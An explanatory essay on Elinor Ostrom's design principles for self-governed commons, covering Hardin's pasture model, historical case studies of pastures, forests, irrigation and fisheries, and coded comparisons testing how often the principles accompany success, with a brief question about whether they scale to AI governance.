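# Ostrom's design principles for self-governed commons, and whether they scale

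## The commons dilemma and Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's design principles are eight features of the institutions that some communities have used to govern a shared fishery, forest, pasture or irrigation system for long periods, in a few cases for centuries. Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), a political scientist at Indiana University, shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she responded to the view, then widespread among economists and officials, that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government takes control or somebody divides it into private property.

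### Common-pool resources, public goods and open access

A common-pool resource is one that is difficult or costly to keep people from using, and whatever one person takes from it is no longer there for anybody else. Economists call the second property subtractability. A groundwater basin is an example, since many landowners can sink a well into it and each litre one of them pumps leaves less for the rest.

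Public goods, such as weather forecasts, are also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. The usual problem with public goods is that too few people contribute to them. Common-pool resources have this problem too, since someone has to clear an irrigation canal, for example, but their users can also deplete them. Users therefore have two kinds of rules. Appropriation rules govern what each user may take, and provision rules govern what each must contribute to upkeep.

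A resource is under open access when anyone may use it because no group holds or enforces rules over it. The term describes the absence of rules rather than the type of resource, so the same forest can be open to all or belong to a state, a company or a village, and its status can change. Governments in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villages had long regulated, and Ostrom cited studies of the disastrous results. Some of the new agencies could not hire enough foresters to enforce their own regulations, and paid the ones they had so badly that bribes became a common supplement to their wages. These forests still had a single legal owner, but they had become open access in practice. The word "commons" here means a shared resource together with the group that uses it and the rules that govern it.

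### Hardin's pasture and the two remedies

The biologist Garrett Hardin did not make this distinction between a commons and open access. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, a gain of nearly 1, but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing because all the herdsmen share it. He therefore keeps adding animals, the others do the same, and the pasture fails. Hardin's main subject was population growth, for which he saw no technical solution, and the pasture was an illustration. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, he attributed the ruin to an "unmanaged commons", a narrower claim that Ostrom's cases do not contradict.

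Ostrom modelled the argument as a game between two herders. Each can either graze half the number of animals the meadow can support or overgraze. The first row below shows their profits with no rules. In the second row, a government fines overgrazers 2 units and never makes a mistake. In the third, the fine is the same, but the government's inspectors judge each herder correctly 70 per cent of the time.

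| | Both restrain | One overgrazes | Both overgraze |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 10 each | 11 to the overgrazer, −1 to the other | 0 each |
| Fine of 2, no errors | 10 each | 9 to the overgrazer, −1 to the other | −2 each |
| Fine of 2, 70% accuracy | 9.4 each | 9.6 to the overgrazer, −1.6 to the other | −1.4 each |

With no rules, a herder earns more by overgrazing whatever the other does: 11 instead of 10 if the other limits grazing, and 0 instead of −1 if the other overgrazes. Both therefore overgraze and earn nothing, although each would have earned 10 if both had limited their grazing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

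For things that people take from a commons, Hardin recommended private property, "or something formally like it"; for pollution, which people put into one, he recommended coercive laws or taxes. He wrote that he favoured only coercion agreed to by a majority of the people affected, which is much closer to Ostrom's view than his reputation suggests. Other writers insisted on one remedy or the other. Ostrom quoted William Ophuls on the "tragic necessity of Leviathan", meaning an all-powerful state, and Robert J. Smith on private property as "the only way" to avoid the tragedy. She observed that they could not both be right, and that both assumed the solution must come from outside.

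The second row of the table shows the case for the state, where restraint pays. The third row shows Ostrom's reply. If inspectors are right with probability *p*, a restrained herder loses an average of 2(1 − *p*) to mistaken fines and an overgrazer loses 2*p* to deserved ones. Restraint pays only when 10 − 2(1 − *p*) is greater than 11 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.75. If inspectors are right 70 per cent of the time, both herders overgraze again and finish worse off than they would without government enforcement. Raising the fine to 10 units lowers the threshold to 0.55, but makes each mistaken fine five times as large. Ostrom argued that the advocates of central control had assumed accurate information and free enforcement without saying so.

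Her objection to private ownership was more practical. Two herders can fence a meadow down the middle, but if rain falls on one half this year and on the other half next year, each will sometimes have grass to spare and sometimes none. They would then need a market in fodder, or insurance, to replace what sharing had provided. It is unclear what dividing fish or flowing water would mean.

She then added a third arrangement. Before the season, the herders negotiate a unanimous agreement on how to share the grazing and the cost of enforcement, and they hire an arbitrator to enforce it. Each earns 10 minus a share of the arbitrator's fee. If either rejects the terms, there is no contract and they return to the original dilemma in the first row, so neither risks a worse outcome by negotiating. They know the meadow from using it every year, and each has a reason to watch the other. Ostrom did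 not offer this as a cure-all either. Herders can misjudge the meadow or stop watching each other, and the arbitrator may fail to enforce the contract.

### What Ostrom claimed

Ostrom argued in 1990 that some users of common-pool resources have escaped the dilemma by their own efforts while others remain caught in it, and that neither the state nor the market succeeds everywhere. She did not claim that communities generally manage these resources well. She wanted to know what separates the two groups, and suggested several possible reasons for failure. Users may have no way to talk or build trust. Powerful members may profit from the disorder and block reform, outside authorities may forbid users to change the rules, or circumstances may change too fast.

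She also limited her study to scarce, renewable resources, each within a single country and with 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. She left out cases where a group could do major harm to outsiders, which excluded all one-way pollution, such as an upstream factory polluting a town below. She compared this approach to a biologist choosing a simple organism in which a process is easy to see, and said that her cases were not a random sample.

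Ostrom first looked for the specific rules that made for success. In a chapter for Ingram and Hong (2009), *Property Rights and Land Policies*, she recalled spending weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics without finding them, because the rules that worked differed from place to place. She then asked more generally what the lasting systems had in common that the failed ones lacked. All the lasting systems shared seven features, and the larger and more complex ones had an eighth. The examples below come from her book and that later chapter.

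1. Clear boundaries: users know who may take from the resource and where it begins and ends. Every September the inshore fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, list the licensed fishers and the named fishing spots, and then draw lots for the spots.
2. Rules that fit: what each user may take suits local conditions and is in proportion to what each contributes. At Alicante in Spain, where a dam stores water, irrigators bid for hours of flow at a Sunday auction, while in drier Murcia they take strictly timed turns; in both places those who get the most water pay the most in fees.
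3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. At Jyalachitti in Nepal a group of forest users received a badly degraded state forest in 1992 and wrote rules of its own, and the forest has regrown considerably; at Dhulikhel, in the same ecological zone, a district office runs the forest, users have no means of expressing a view on the rules, and conditions were getting worse.
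4. Monitoring: those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. On one Peruvian irrigation system neighbours water their fields on the same day in a known order, so farmers waiting for their turn watch the one before them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the gravity or repetition of the offence. In the hills of Nepal Ostrom saw a "cow jail", a pen in the middle of a village for a cow belonging to a farmer who had ignored a spoken warning; he got it back for a modest fee, after the whole village had seen whose cow it was.
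6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home. A committee at Jyalachitti deals with small quarrels over the harvest, and the full assembly takes the harder ones.
7. Recognition of the right to organise: governments do not challenge the users' authority to make rules. The Alanya fishers deposit their signed list with the mayor and the local gendarme, who accept it and leave the policing to the fishers.
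8. Nested enterprises, for resources that belong to a larger system: small groups organise inside larger ones, each layer with its own tasks. On a big irrigation network one set of rules may divide water among the main branches and another among the farmers along a single channel.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed studies of the principles and split three of them in two, a change Ostrom accepted. Principle 1 became clear boundaries around the group of users (1A) and around the resource (1B). Principle 2 became the fit between rules and local conditions (2A) and the proportion between what users take and what they give (2B). Principle 4 became monitoring of the users (4A) and of the resource (4B). The split matters because a community can meet one half of a principle without the other. A fishing village may know exactly who belongs to its group even though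 its fish swim beyond the waters it controls, or it may catch every poacher without noticing that the stock is shrinking.

Ostrom's design principles are regularities that an observer finds in institutions that have lasted. She did not think that fishers and irrigators had them in mind when they made their rules. Two decades after the book, she acknowledged that the term "design principles" had confused many readers and that perhaps she should have said "best practices", the phrase that the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* now uses. But "best practices" sounds even more like advice to copy, and she warned planners against treating the list as a blueprint. She preferred to turn each principle into a question for the people concerned, such as who monitors the system and what they gain by doing it well.

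Ostrom did not regard the list as proven. In 1990 she called it "quite speculative" and declined to say that any principle was necessary. By 2009 she thought it unlikely that any such list could be both necessary and sufficient. She thought that meeting most of the principles improved a group's chances, and that a group meeting none would probably fail fairly soon. Researchers have had to code other cases to test the principles, because the cases that suggested them cannot also be used to test them.

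### The user as Ostrom saw him

Hardin's herdsman considers only his own interests and calculates them correctly. A group of such people should never arrive at the eight principles, because making rules takes time and benefits everyone in the group, including those who skipped the meeting. The rules are therefore a public good, as are watching for cheats and punishing them. A purely selfish user would leave all this work to others, so each remedy for the first dilemma creates another. Yet Ostrom reported in the Ingram and Hong volume that some users, "but not all", do make rules, follow them at some personal sacrifice, monitor one another and take on the burden of punishing.

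Ostrom therefore started from different assumptions about people. She assumed that resource users are fallible. They have partial information, rely on rules of thumb, and learn by using the same resource repeatedly. She assumed the same of officials, and refused to suppose that some people are incompetent while others know everything. Users are also willing to adopt norms, meaning they come to value or dislike an act, such as breaking a promise, apart from what it earns them, though people differ in how much weight they give to this. They cooperate on condition that others do. A herder will hold back his own herd if most of his neighbours hold back theirs, and will stop if he finds that he has been the only one.

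Ostrom called this last trait quasi-voluntary compliance, a term she borrowed from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Levi used it to describe taxpayers, most of whom pay without anyone forcing them at the time, but keep paying only while they believe that others pay too and that the authorities catch those who do not. Levi mostly had rulers in mind as the enforcers, whereas the users in Ostrom's cases had to enforce the rules themselves.

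Conditional cooperation ties the principles together. A user whose cooperation depends on others' restraint needs to know who the others are (principle 1), to think the bargain fair (2 and 3), and to be able to check whether people are keeping it (4). In the formal models of the 1980s that explained cooperation without an outside enforcer, players knew everything that happened in earlier rounds, and a single breach ended cooperation for good. Real users must find out for themselves what their neighbours did, and they can forgive a lapse in a bad year if they can tell it from a habit.

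### Beyond the single community

The eighth principle deals with layers of governance and leads to the broader idea of polycentric governance, in which many centres of decision are formally independent but take account of one another through competition, contracts, cooperation or shared means of settling conflicts. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers saw only chaos in the overlap of towns, districts and agencies. Nested groups can form part of such an arrangement, but polycentric governance does not require a single body at the top. Independence alone does not make the centres work as a system. They may instead get in each other's way, so each case has to be examined separately.

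The original cases involve at most 15,000 people, and none crosses a national border, so they leave open whether the same conditions can hold among ocean-going fleets or sovereign states. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) examines this move from local lessons to global challenges. The question now also arises for artificial intelligence, because the firms and states racing to build the most advanced systems are fewer than the households of a small village, but the states among them have no government above them to back an agreement.

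## Case histories: how villages watch one another and why small fines work

Ostrom drew her principles from mountain pastures and forests in Switzerland and Japan and from irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. These institutions ranged from over a century to over a thousand years old when she wrote. People could often have gained by breaking the rules. Stolen water could save a farmer's whole crop in a dry season, while fines were rarely more than a small fraction of what a thief stood to gain. Most people kept the rules anyway, and Ostrom relied on other scholars' fieldwork and archives to explain why.

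### Pastures and forests

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep, dry slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families own their fields and gardens privately and share ownership of the forest and the summer pastures, called the alp. On 1 February 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the common land. An outsider who bought a field gained no right to the commons unless the existing members admitted him. A 1517 rule forbade citizens to send more cows to the alp than they could feed through the winter. The anthropologist Robert Netting found the villagers still enforcing it in the 1970s.

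The winter rule is easy to check. Hired herdsmen tend all the cows together, and someone has to count them at the start because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many cows it sent. The same count shows who has exceeded his quota. The official who fines him keeps half the money. The village manages timber in a similar way. The village forester marks the trees, teams of households fell them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles, and a lottery decides who gets which pile. Nobody may cut at any other time.

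In Japan, thousands of villages held about 12 million hectares of forest and mountain meadow in common during the Tokugawa period (1600–1867). The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three of them: Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka. The village headman set the day when people could start gathering each product. The mountain was usually closed at other times, so anyone found there was obviously breaking a rule. To share out winter fodder, one village sent one adult from each household to an assigned zone. They waited for the temple bell, then cut the grass in a line. Later they tied it into equal bundles and drew lots for them.

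Most of these villages hired "detectives", who patrolled in pairs on horseback every day. Some villages gave the job to young men as a position of prestige, and others rotated it among all eligible men. A detective could demand cash and sake from an offender and keep them for himself. The offender also lost whatever he had cut, and had to pay the village a fine to recover his tools and horse. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's reluctance to make amends. In the worst cases the village ostracised or banished him.

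A former detective from Hirano told McKean that he had once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises on the closed mountain. They thought the headman had set the opening day too late to save their crops. The village enforced the closure by fining them, but it avoided treating its leading families as ordinary thieves by letting the group donate to the school instead of giving the usual sake.

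### Water at Valencia, fish at Alanya

On 29 May 1435, eighty-four farmers who shared two canals near Valencia met in a monastery to approve written regulations. These set out who had a right to water, how to share it in good years and bad, who would maintain the canals, and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some of the region's water rules were older than the Christian reconquest of the city in 1238.

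When water is scarce, as it usually is there, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order from the head of the canal to the tail. When the water reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as he needs, provided he wastes none. If he is not ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops that most need water come first, and officials increasingly decide how long each farmer may have it.

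The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, or chief executive, who must farm land the canal serves. He employs guards to patrol the canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals hold a water court outside the cathedral, with no lawyers and many onlookers. They question the parties and decide at once. The syndic of the canal in dispute does not take part in the decision. Farmers can bring complaints against guards and syndics as well as each other.

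In the early 1970s the fishers of Alanya fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. The local cooperative, to which about half of the roughly 100 fishers belonged, spent more than a decade trying out alternatives. It settled on a lottery, held each September, that assigns each boat a starting spot. Every day until January each boat moves one spot east, and from January to May one spot west. The fish migrate in the opposite direction in both periods, so all the boats get an equal chance at them. A fisher whose turn it is at a good spot will be there early, so anyone who tries to take it will meet him. Breaches were few, and the fishers settled them in the coffeehouse.

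### Why anyone bothers to watch

A purely selfish user would leave the watching to others, but the rules in these cases change what it costs and what it earns.

The rota lets farmers watch one another with almost no extra effort. Suppose a farmer on a Valencian canal is coming to the end of his turn and would like to keep his gate open a little longer. The next farmer would like to start early, and he is already waiting nearby because he will miss his turn if he is away when the water comes. Each can see the other, and each loses water if the other cheats.

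Users reward watching when it takes more effort. Guards in the Spanish systems kept part of the fines, as the Japanese detectives kept the sake, and anyone who caught a rule-breaker gained standing among his neighbours. A guard who lives partly on fines has a motive to invent offences, but the farmers could also watch the guards and dismiss them.

Watching also provides information. Ostrom argued that a farmer who watches and catches nobody learns that his neighbours are keeping the rules, and that he can safely go on keeping them himself. Earlier theorists had assumed that he was wasting his time. In any system of mutual watching, people may stop watching if everyone obeys and there is no one to catch, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. A farmer who wants to know whether he is the only one obeying has a reason to keep watching even when he catches no one. But he may not watch often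 enough, and some cheating will probably persist where watching takes real effort.

### What a small fine does

The farmer in this account complies quasi-voluntarily, like Levi's taxpayers. Levi thought such people comply only if they see that others do too and that the arrangement is achieving its purpose. She argued that conditional cooperation depends on coercion, because enforcement assures people who obey that others are not taking advantage of them. Earlier writers had treated conditional cooperation as an alternative to coercion.

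In Ostrom's version, each user commits himself to following the rules except in a dire emergency. A small first fine can support this commitment. It stops the theft and damages the offender's reputation, because the guard will tell everybody. It also shows him that the guards are paying attention and will probably catch others who try the same thing, so he has less reason to fear that he is the only one obeying.

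A large fine might do more harm than good. If a normally honest farmer steals water once to save his crop, a heavy penalty may leave him resentful and less willing to obey the rules in future. His neighbours may also remember that they could be in his position next year. Penalties rise for a man who steals repeatedly, because others may stop complying when they see him get away with it.

The best figures come from Castellón, an irrigation system much like Valencia's, where books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. The historian Thomas Glick counted 441 fines in the first year and 499 in the second. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42 per cent of the offences were attempts to get water illegally, and most of the others were careless acts such as flooding a road. The regulations allowed high fines, but the actual fines were a few pennies at most. They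 varied with the seriousness of the offence and the state of the economy, and probably with what the offender could afford.

Ostrom used these books to estimate how often people stole water. Castellón had about 1,000 households, each with perhaps 25 chances a year to take water illegally, or about 25,000 chances in all. The books record about 200 thefts a year, which is 0.8 per cent of those chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers took only about 3 per cent of their chances.

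The estimate is rough. It uses the number of households in place of the number of irrigators, and a short list of fines could mean either that farmers were honest or that guards were lazy. Laziness seems less likely, since the guards alone imposed almost one fine a day and farmers could bring cases themselves. About two-thirds of the people fined in a year appear in the book only once. This fits the idea that a few pennies and some embarrassment were enough to correct them, although some may have offended again without anyone noticing.

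Sometimes the watchers imposed no penalty. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in one of McKean's villages was breaking the rules of the commons at night. Inspectors who saw them kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass. The thieves took only what they desperately needed, and the commons survived. A group can tolerate less cheating when one cheat can do more damage. In the village of Shiwa, during a severe drought, the temptation to break the dikes and steal water was so strong that all the adult men, including the guards, patrolled together every night.

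An invented example shows how detection and fines combine. A farmer gains 10 by taking water out of turn. If a guard catches him, he pays a fine of 1, and there is a 0.2 chance that the breach ends a sharing arrangement worth 100 to him. With a detection rate of *p*, his expected loss is

*p* × (1 + 0.2 × 100) = 21*p*.

Suppose an irrigator gains 10 by stealing water. If a guard catches him, he expects to lose 21, made up of a fine of 1 and 20 from the risk to his arrangement with the other irrigators. If guards catch 80 per cent of thefts, his expected loss from stealing is 16.8 and he leaves the water alone. If they catch 30 per cent, it is 6.3 and he takes it. The break-even rate is just under 48 per cent. Raising the fine to 10 while detection stays at 30 per cent increases his expected loss only to 9, so stealing still pays. Detection matters more than the size of the fine here because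 getting caught puts the arrangement at risk as well as bringing a fine.

The result depends heavily on the 100. A man who is passing through and has no stake in the arrangement risks losing only 1, so he will steal even if the guards are certain to catch him. A local farmer whose crop is dying will also steal if he stands to gain 30, because that is more than the 21 he would expect to lose if detection were certain. He will then pay his small fine and most likely go back to keeping the rules. If the fine had been heavy enough to stop him, he would have lost the crop.

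### Where the arrangements failed

At Bodrum, some 400 kilometres west of Alanya, about 400 fishers worked a coastal fishery that had done well until the 1970s. The Turkish government then encouraged some of them to build trawlers and rarely enforced its ban on trawling within three miles of the shore. The trawlers' early profits attracted more boats, until the whole fleet was earning less than it cost to run. A cooperative tried to mediate, but it had disappeared by 1983. Bodrum had no effective limit on who could fish (principle 1), little monitoring (4) and nowhere for the competing groups to make rules or settle disputes (3 and 6).

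The Bay of Izmir had 1,800 fishers and 700 small boats. The coast guard patrolled the bay, and trawlers were not the problem. Each of the several cooperatives represented a different kind of fisher and was in conflict with at least one other. The fishers had no working rules for sharing the catch or limiting crowding (principle 2), and no larger body in which the cooperatives could settle their differences (principles 6 and 8).

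In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), Ostrom offered a way to see why such groups get stuck. A user *i* compares *D*, the extra benefit he expects from new rules, with three costs: negotiating them (*C*₁), changing how he works (*C*₂), and monitoring and maintaining the system over time (*C*₃). He supports the change only if

*D*ᵢ > *C*₁ᵢ + *C*₂ᵢ + *C*₃ᵢ.

New rules are possible only if every member of some group large enough to adopt them expects to gain. At Izmir almost any limit would have favoured one type of gear over another, so such a group was hard to assemble. At Alanya everyone fished with nets from similar small boats, and the rota for fishing spots gave them all the same chances.

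The village of Mawelle in Sri Lanka is a more troubling case because its fishers had good rules and followed them. They took turns casting very large nets from the beach, in an order that gave every net a share of the best times and places. The anthropologist Paul Alexander lived there for two years, and although the village was violent, he saw no dispute over whose turn it was. But the fishers could not limit the number of nets. There were 32 in 1933, 71 in 1945 and 108 by 1966, when 20 or 30 would have been enough. In 1971 the average net was cast seven times.

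Most of the fishers at Mawelle wanted a limit on nets, and the law provided for one. But in the 1960s the leaders of rival village factions traded votes for permission to register new nets. When the other owners tried to exclude these nets by restarting the sequence early, the dispute ended in a brawl at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. Mawelle lacked an enforceable boundary (principle 1) and a government that respected its rules (principle 7). Alanya's rota may have the same weakness, since any licensed fisher can enter the lottery and Turkish law did not limit the number of licences.

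In several Sri Lankan irrigation projects, Ostrom found that farmers nearest the source take all the water they can, legally or otherwise, and those downstream go short. Her main example was Kirindi Oya, which the British completed in 1920. Farmers have reason to take extra because rice suffers badly from too little water and hardly at all from too much, and a flooded field needs less weeding. They also rarely pay the full cost of their water, and many pay nothing. In one large programme, the planners assumed that farmers would use 8.3 feet of water a year to grow two crops, but farmers in the country's main projects were using 12 to 15 feet.

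The Valencian farmers faced much the same temptation, but they had a fixed order of turns and guards they could dismiss. The Sri Lankan projects had no reliable rules for sharing water (principle 2), and the officials who ran them had not involved the farmers in making rules (3) or ensured that rules were effectively enforced (4 and 5). The government reorganised the projects several times without winning the farmers' cooperation, but in one large system farmers began to cooperate after an experimental project organised them from the ground up.

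### What case histories cannot show

Ostrom chose her long-lived cases because they had lasted. They disprove the claim that users always ruin what they share, and in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1999), Ostrom firmly concluded that overuse is not inevitable. But they do not show how often villages with detectives and graduated fines succeed. Other villages may have had both and lost their forests anyway, and we are less likely to hear about them. Ostrom added some failures for comparison, but only a few, and she already knew how each case had turned out when she looked for what it lacked.

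The causes of success and failure are inferred from cases that differ in many ways at once. Ostrom noted that the successful communities had stable populations, expected their grandchildren to inherit the land, and had no sharp divisions of wealth or ethnicity. In Törbel, late marriage, celibacy and emigration limited the number of people using the commons until the nineteenth century. Japan's population barely grew between 1721 and 1846. But Mawelle's population grew by 70 per cent between 1901 and 1931, and newcomers crowded into the fishery at Bodrum. Lower pressure on the resource might explain much of the difference in how these places fared.

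The farmers of Castellón may have needed only small fines because they were already honest. The fine books would look much the same if the fines had kept the farmers honest. The origins of the oldest institutions are lost, so nobody can check whether good behaviour came before the rules.

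## Coded comparisons of many cases: how often the principles go with success

Researchers estimate how often villages with guards and small fines keep their forests by coding published case studies. They gather many cases, ask the same yes-or-no questions about each (were there monitors? did the resource last?) and count the answers. Coding discards most of the detail that makes a case history convincing, but it lets researchers compare the successes with a good number of failures.

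### Why Ostrom stopped looking for specific rules

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University began coding cases in the 1980s. They spent more than two years on the coding manual, because the anthropologists, engineers and historians who had written the case studies rarely recorded the same things. They screened over 500 studies and kept the few that described the users, their strategies, their rules and the state of the resource. From these, Edella Schlager coded 44 groups of inshore fishers and Shui Yan Tang coded 47 irrigation systems.

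Eleven of Schlager's groups had no organisation. The other 33 had informal rules about who could fish where, and how. Of Tang's irrigation systems, 18 of the 25 run by farmers performed well, compared with 7 of the 12 run by government agencies. Ostrom's summary leaves ten systems out of this comparison and gives the government figure as 40 per cent, although 7 out of 12 is 58 per cent. The size of the farmers' advantage is therefore uncertain.

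The coding helps to explain why Ostrom's search for specific successful rules failed. The team had recorded 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take, such as shares based on landholding, past use or a lottery. With fewer than a hundred cases, many of these rules could appear only a handful of times. The self-organised systems had only more general features in common. All had some rule about who could use the resource, some rule for sharing it out, active monitoring and local penalties. None ended cooperation for good after a single breach, although the formal models had assumed they would.

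### Seventy-seven cases, one principle at a time

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested the principles against 91 studies published after Ostrom's book, rating each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies were more critical on average, at 2.33, while the averages for the different kinds of empirical study ranged from 3.50 to 4.04.

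Of the 91 studies, the 31 that never mentioned the principles were slightly more favourable to them than the 60 designed to evaluate them (3.97 against 3.60, a difference that could easily be chance). This suggests that the support didn't arise only because Ostrom's followers were looking for it.

The team then coded 77 individual cases from the more detailed studies. They counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term management of the resource, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown, though what should count as success is disputed. For each principle, the coders entered 1 if the case showed it was present and 0 if the case showed it was absent, and left the entry blank if the author did not mention it or was unclear. When the coders disagreed with an author's judgement, they used the author's.

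The analysis split monitoring into two questions: whether monitors existed, and whether they were users or accountable to users. Ostrom's revised list later divided it differently, into monitoring the users and monitoring the resource.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear group of users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 | 0.69 |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 | 0.31 |
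| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 0.63 |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| 3. Users help make the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 | 0.47 |
| 4. Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 | 0.59 |
| 4. Monitors are accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 | 0.79 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 | 0.40 |
| 6. Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 | 0.43 |
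| 7. Government recognition | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.31 |
| 8. Nested enterprises | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |

The last column measures how closely a principle goes with success. Phi is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if every success has the principle and every failure lacks it. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of successes with and without the principle, and *c* and *d* the same for failures. Then

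φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

Accountable monitors were present in 27 of 29 successful cases and one of nine failures, so phi is (27 × 8 − 2 × 1) / √(29 × 9 × 28 × 10), or about 214/270, which is 0.79. Nested enterprises were present in 27 of 31 successes and 13 of 20 failures, and the same calculation gives about 137/522, or 0.26. Phi is lower for nested enterprises mainly because they were much more common than accountable monitors among the failures, while the two were almost equally common among the successes.

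The phi values here are calculated from the counts. They match the values Cox and colleagues published for every principle except the two halves of principle 2. The published table gives 0.74 for local fit and 0.63 for proportionality, but the counts give 0.63 for local fit and 0.82 for proportionality. On the corrected figures, proportionality has the strongest association with success, although it is based on only 22 cases.

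The two principles that concern levels above the community, government recognition and nesting, have the weakest association with success. The association for resource boundaries is barely stronger than that for recognition. Nesting is also the only principle whose association was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas 2009), an earlier version of the review based on 112 studies, found the same two principles at the bottom, with 34 cases supporting nesting and 16 against, and 46 supporting recognition and 17 against.

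This is awkward for anyone who hopes to build a global commons out of local ones, since nesting is supposed to connect them. But the figures do not show that nesting fails at larger scales. They come from communities, some of which may have had little need for higher layers, and a community can belong to a sound federation and still fail because nobody watches the forest. Cox and colleagues thought that several principles, including nesting, could plausibly apply to higher levels of government, but said they had no evidence either way because they had not analysed large systems.

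### Which principles work together

Testing the principles one at a time misses how they depend on one another. For example, fines for stealing water do little if nobody is watching the canal. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, therefore recoded 69 of the 77 cases, keeping only irrigation systems, fisheries and forests. They also used a stricter test of success, which required that the resource had not deteriorated and that its users had no serious problems with conflict or trust. By this test, 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed.

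A case could have up to 11 principles, with the parts of subdivided principles counted separately. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 and failures 4.3. Among irrigation systems, 30 per cent of those with fewer than six principles succeeded, compared with 86 per cent of those with more than nine. The figures were 20 and 83 per cent for forests, and 0 and 100 per cent for fisheries. The paper also states that every case with ten or eleven principles succeeded, which conflicts with the 86 per cent for irrigation and 83 per cent for forests.

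To find which combinations mattered, the team used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that groups cases with exactly the same conditions and then removes conditions that make no difference. If two successful irrigation systems are alike except that only one has nested layers, the method removes nesting from that combination. It requires complete information, which only 27 of the 69 cases had.

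Among these, successful irrigation systems and forests had either all the principles except nesting or all except a say for users in making the rules. Fisheries succeeded only with all 11 principles. But 13 of the 20 fishery cases had no information on whether monitors were accountable, so the result for fisheries rests on at most seven cases.

When Baggio and colleagues mapped which principles tended to appear together across all 20 fisheries, they got nearly the opposite result. Successful fisheries seemed to need fewer principles than successful irrigation systems, and accountable monitors and graduated sanctions rarely appeared with the others. But the fishery studies lacked information on these two principles more often than on any others, in 65 and 60 per cent of cases, so missing information could have produced the whole pattern.

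The finding on principle 2 is firmer. In all three kinds of resource, successful cases usually combined rules that fit local conditions with benefits proportional to contributions, and failures rarely had both. Failures also tended to lack accountable monitors and graduated sanctions. This matches the table's counts for proportionality and accountable monitors, but graduated sanctions appear more important here than their phi of 0.40 suggests.

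Baggio and colleagues proposed that the other differences depend on how far the resource moves and how much equipment it takes to use it. An irrigator at the end of a canal can look upstream to see why he is short of water, so monitoring is practical. Fishers who chase tuna across the open sea are much harder to monitor, so deciding who may fish at all matters more. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it directly. They put all fisheries in one group, including those for oysters, which stay in place.

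### The cases that did not fit

Nine of the 69 cases went against the pattern. Five failed with at least eight principles present, and four succeeded with five or fewer. Barnett, Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *An iterative approach to case study analysis*, returned to the original texts to find out why.

The successes are harder to interpret than the failures. Authors describe what they find in a village and seldom list what it lacks, so a success with only four recorded principles may have had nine. The failures had most of the principles recorded, and the missing ones could sometimes explain the failure. Barnett and colleagues concluded that the nine cases did not contradict Ostrom's theory.

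That conclusion is weaker evidence than the original counts. With 11 principles to choose from, a reader who already knows that a case failed can usually find one that was not fully met and use it to explain the failure. The team also reread only the cases that did not fit the theory. Some of the 60 that did might have fit less well on a second reading.

### Blank entries and disagreeing coders

Blank entries affect all of these results. Only 38 of the 77 cases in Cox and colleagues had usable information on accountable monitors, and only nine of those were failures. If five more failures had turned out to have accountable monitors, phi would drop from 0.79 to 0.56. The averages of 8.7 and 4.3 have a similar weakness, since they count a principle only when the author reported it. The gap between them would widen if authors described successful villages more fully than failed ones. It is somewhat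 reassuring that successes and failures divide more sharply in the 27 complete cases.

Coders can disagree even when they have a full text. In Maharashtra, India, three forest communities had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the one that managed its forest well applied them strictly. In the Tanzanian village of Endabeg, residents belonged to an assembly that was supposed to govern the grazing land but could not do so effectively. A coder who goes by the written rules would record the relevant principle as present in all four places.

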